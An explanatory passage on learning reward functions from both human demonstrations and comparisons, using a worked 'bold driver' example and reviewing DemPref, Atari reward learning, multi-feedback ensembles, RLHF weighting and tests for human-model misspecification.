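### A driver who is bolder than they want their car to be

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that people want autonomous cars to drive more timidly than they themselves do. Suppose a driver's true reward is 1 per unit of speed and 2 per unit of distance from other cars. Their comparisons are Boltzmann choices under this reward with β = 1, but they drive as if the reward were 2 per unit of speed and 1 per unit of distance, also with β = 1.

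Each choice concerns one unit of one feature, and both sources contain equally many choices about each. The learner correctly assumes β_C = 1. With unlimited data, its estimate depends on β_D as follows:

| Assumed β_D | Speed | Distance | Distance relative to speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (demonstrations ignored) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.19 | 2.18 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 1.57 | 2.00 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.00 |
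| 2 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

As β_D grows further, the last column approaches 0.5, the ratio in the demonstrations. Above β_D = 1, the car gives up a unit of distance for a unit of speed, which the driver would not want.

Even when the learner uses the driver's real noise level, β_D = 1, it infers equal weights for the two features. β describes how often the driver departs from the weights 2 and 1, but not how far those weights are from the true ones. More data in the same proportions doesn't change the estimate, but changing the proportions does. With β_D still at 1 and ten demonstrated choices for every comparison, the learner infers 1.88 for speed and 1.07 for distance. With ten comparisons for every demonstrated choice, it infers 1.07 for speed and 1.88 for distance.

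### Early systems that used both

Bıyık and colleagues' DemPref algorithm uses demonstrations to form an initial belief about the reward, then asks for comparisons to refine it. Its default β_D is 0.02, while the formula for comparisons implicitly uses 1, so the designers had already given the demonstrations little weight.

In simulation, one demonstration and 10 comparisons matched the accuracy of 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in Lunar Lander and 20 with a Fetch robot arm. Three demonstrations did better than one in Lunar Lander and, at first, in driving. With the Fetch arm, three did worse than one, though still better than none. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to poor demonstrations, since good ones are hard to give with the arm and several poor ones concentrate the initial belief on the wrong rewards.

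Their formula for the initial belief could add to such errors, because it omits the denominator of the Boltzmann probability. If every available route crosses at least five muddy cells and the demonstrator crosses exactly five, the full formula counts this as evidence that they dislike mud, whereas without the denominator the same route counts as evidence that they like it. A low β_D limits the effect of this error.

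Fifteen people then trained a real Fetch arm, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They significantly preferred the combined method and thought the robot did the task better when trained that way, but they did not find the method significantly easier to use. Many had struggled to steer the arm. With demonstrations alone, the learner often overvalued avoiding the obstacle, and in a test where the obstacle was closer, the robot sometimes didn't try to reach its goal.

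Bıyık and colleagues also argue that demonstrations should come first, since a learner that already knows something can choose better questions. Their proof is sound for a single question but doesn't extend to several, because picking the most informative question each time may not give the best sequence. Still, starting with demonstrations had a small, consistent advantage in simulations. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* also found this order best in gridworlds with error-free feedback. If the demonstrations are biased, though, the learner may be confident in a wrong conclusion and so never ask about it.

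*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined the sources on a larger scale, with nine games and up to 6,800 comparisons. In most runs, a program that knew the game's score answered the comparisons. The agent first imitated an expert's play and then maximised a reward fitted to the comparisons. A second version also added automatic labels ranking clips of the expert above clips of the early agent. These labels counted as much as an annotator's answers, which amounts to using the same β for both.

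With about 1,000 comparisons, the combination beat pure imitation in seven games. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed for a given level of performance, and without them the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. But errors in one source still did harm:

- In Enduro, where the expert played relatively poorly, demonstrations lowered the agent's score even without automatic labels.
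- In Breakout, the automatic labels hurt because the expert never used the best strategy, tunnelling behind the wall.
- In Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, human annotators produced worse results than the program. They tried to encourage promising behaviour, and the learned reward sometimes trapped the agent in pointless repetition.

The agent also had the demonstrations in the runs with human annotators, but it used them only to train its policy, so they could not directly correct the reward.

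### Later work and language models

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to six types of simulated feedback in ten environments, training a separate reward model for each type and combining them in an ensemble. Descriptions of groups of similar states and actions generally worked best, but demonstrations were best in one swimming task. Averaging reward models does not remove the weighting problem, because the designer must still choose each model's scale.

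Metz and colleagues make the modest assumption that every demonstration is preferable to random behaviour. The bold driver satisfies it, but the fitted reward can still reflect the driver's bias. If the driver's demonstrations contain 2 more units of speed and 1 more unit of distance than random driving, the most probable weight vector of any fixed length again has speed and distance weights in the ratio 2 to 1.

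Language model developers often combine the two sources in sequence. They train a model to imitate written answers, fit a reward to comparisons, and then maximise that reward with a penalty, weighted by λ, for moving away from the imitating model. By the formula given earlier, the final probability of an answer is proportional to its probability under imitation times exp(r/λ), so λ sets the relative weight of the two sources.

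Suppose the demonstrators write a confident answer three times as often as a cautious one, but the reward learned from comparisons is higher by 1 for the cautious answer. The final model chooses the cautious answer 48 per cent of the time with λ = 1 and 71 per cent of the time with λ = 0.5. If the learner assumes twice the true β for the comparisons, the reward difference halves, and the model chooses the cautious answer only 48 per cent of the time even with λ = 0.5. The wrong β therefore changes which answer the model chooses more often, even though the cautious answer still has the higher learned reward.

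### Disagreement as a test

A learner can fit each source separately and then fit one reward to both, leaving the ratio of β_D to β_C free. If the joint fit is worse than the separate fits by more than chance can explain, either at least one human model is wrong or the person wanted different things in the two tasks. For the bold driver, about 50 choices per feature from each source would detect the conflict four times out of five at the 5 per cent significance level.

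The test needs at least two features that both sources cover, because a different β can explain any difference in the size of a single weight. In the muddy-cell example, the sources cover different features, so no amount of data reveals the error.

Freedman and colleagues point out that a choice the learner's model rules out reveals misspecification immediately, and they propose that the robot then revert to a safe baseline policy. A Boltzmann model never provides such clear evidence, because it gives every available option some probability. Conflict between the two data sources is weaker evidence of misspecification, but it can appear even when each source fits its own model perfectly.

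A disagreement between the two sources does not show which one is wrong, and both may be. Both sources gave the wrong puddle penalty for the walker who believed that F was a dead end. If the walker had correct beliefs, only the comparisons would mislead the learner, because it wrongly assumes that people judge clips by partial return.

Agreement between the two sources is reassuring only if they would probably have gone wrong in different ways. Suppose each source has a 20 per cent chance of reversing the order of two features. If these errors are independent and the sources agree, they are right 94 per cent of the time. If the sources always err together, they are right only 80 per cent of the time, even though they agree.

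Comparisons and demonstrations can easily share an error, such as a distorted perception of gains and losses or, if people judge by regret, false beliefs about the ice. When they do, combining them makes the learner more confident in the same wrong reward.

### What each remedy assumes

One remedy is to estimate β separately for each source, for example with a calibration task that has a known reward. This assumes that people's errors are roughly Boltzmann and stay the same across tasks. If the bold driver had to pursue a known reward of 1 for speed and 2 for distance and showed the same bias, the best-fitting β_D would be 0.79. The joint estimate would then be 1.52 for speed and 1.65 for distance. This correctly ranks distance above speed, but makes it worth only 1.08 times as much instead of twice as much. Lowering β_D gives the demonstrations less weight but does not correct their bias.

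The learner could instead give less weight to data that fit badly, but this assumes that most of the data are right. With ten demonstrated choices per comparison and β_D = 1, the joint estimate is so close to the demonstrations that the KL divergence per choice is about ninety times larger for the comparisons than for the demonstrations. The learner would therefore discard the comparisons, which are the unbiased source. Down-weighting makes more sense for occasional careless answers than for a bias that affects a whole source.

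Keeping several human models in play requires a different assumption, that at least one of them is nearly right. The learner gives each model m a prior probability and averages over them:

P(data | R) = Σ_m P(m) P(data | R, m)

Simulations by Chan and colleagues suggest that a model can help without being exact. Suppose one model treats the driver as unbiased, and another assumes the driver acts as if speed were worth twice its true value and distance half its true value. With 50 choices per feature from each source, the data favour the second model by about 39 to 1 on average, and under that model the learner infers the true weights.

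A third model explains the data equally well. It assumes that the driving reflects the true reward and that people become too timid when they judge clips, so the true weights are 2 for speed and 1 for distance. More data from the same two sources cannot separate these explanations, for the same reason that a single source cannot separate bias from reward. A calibration task could separate them if the bias carries over to it. Until then, the learner can keep both rewards and prefer actions that are acceptable under both. A single joint estimate at β_D = 1 would instead value speed and distance equally, which neither explanation supports.
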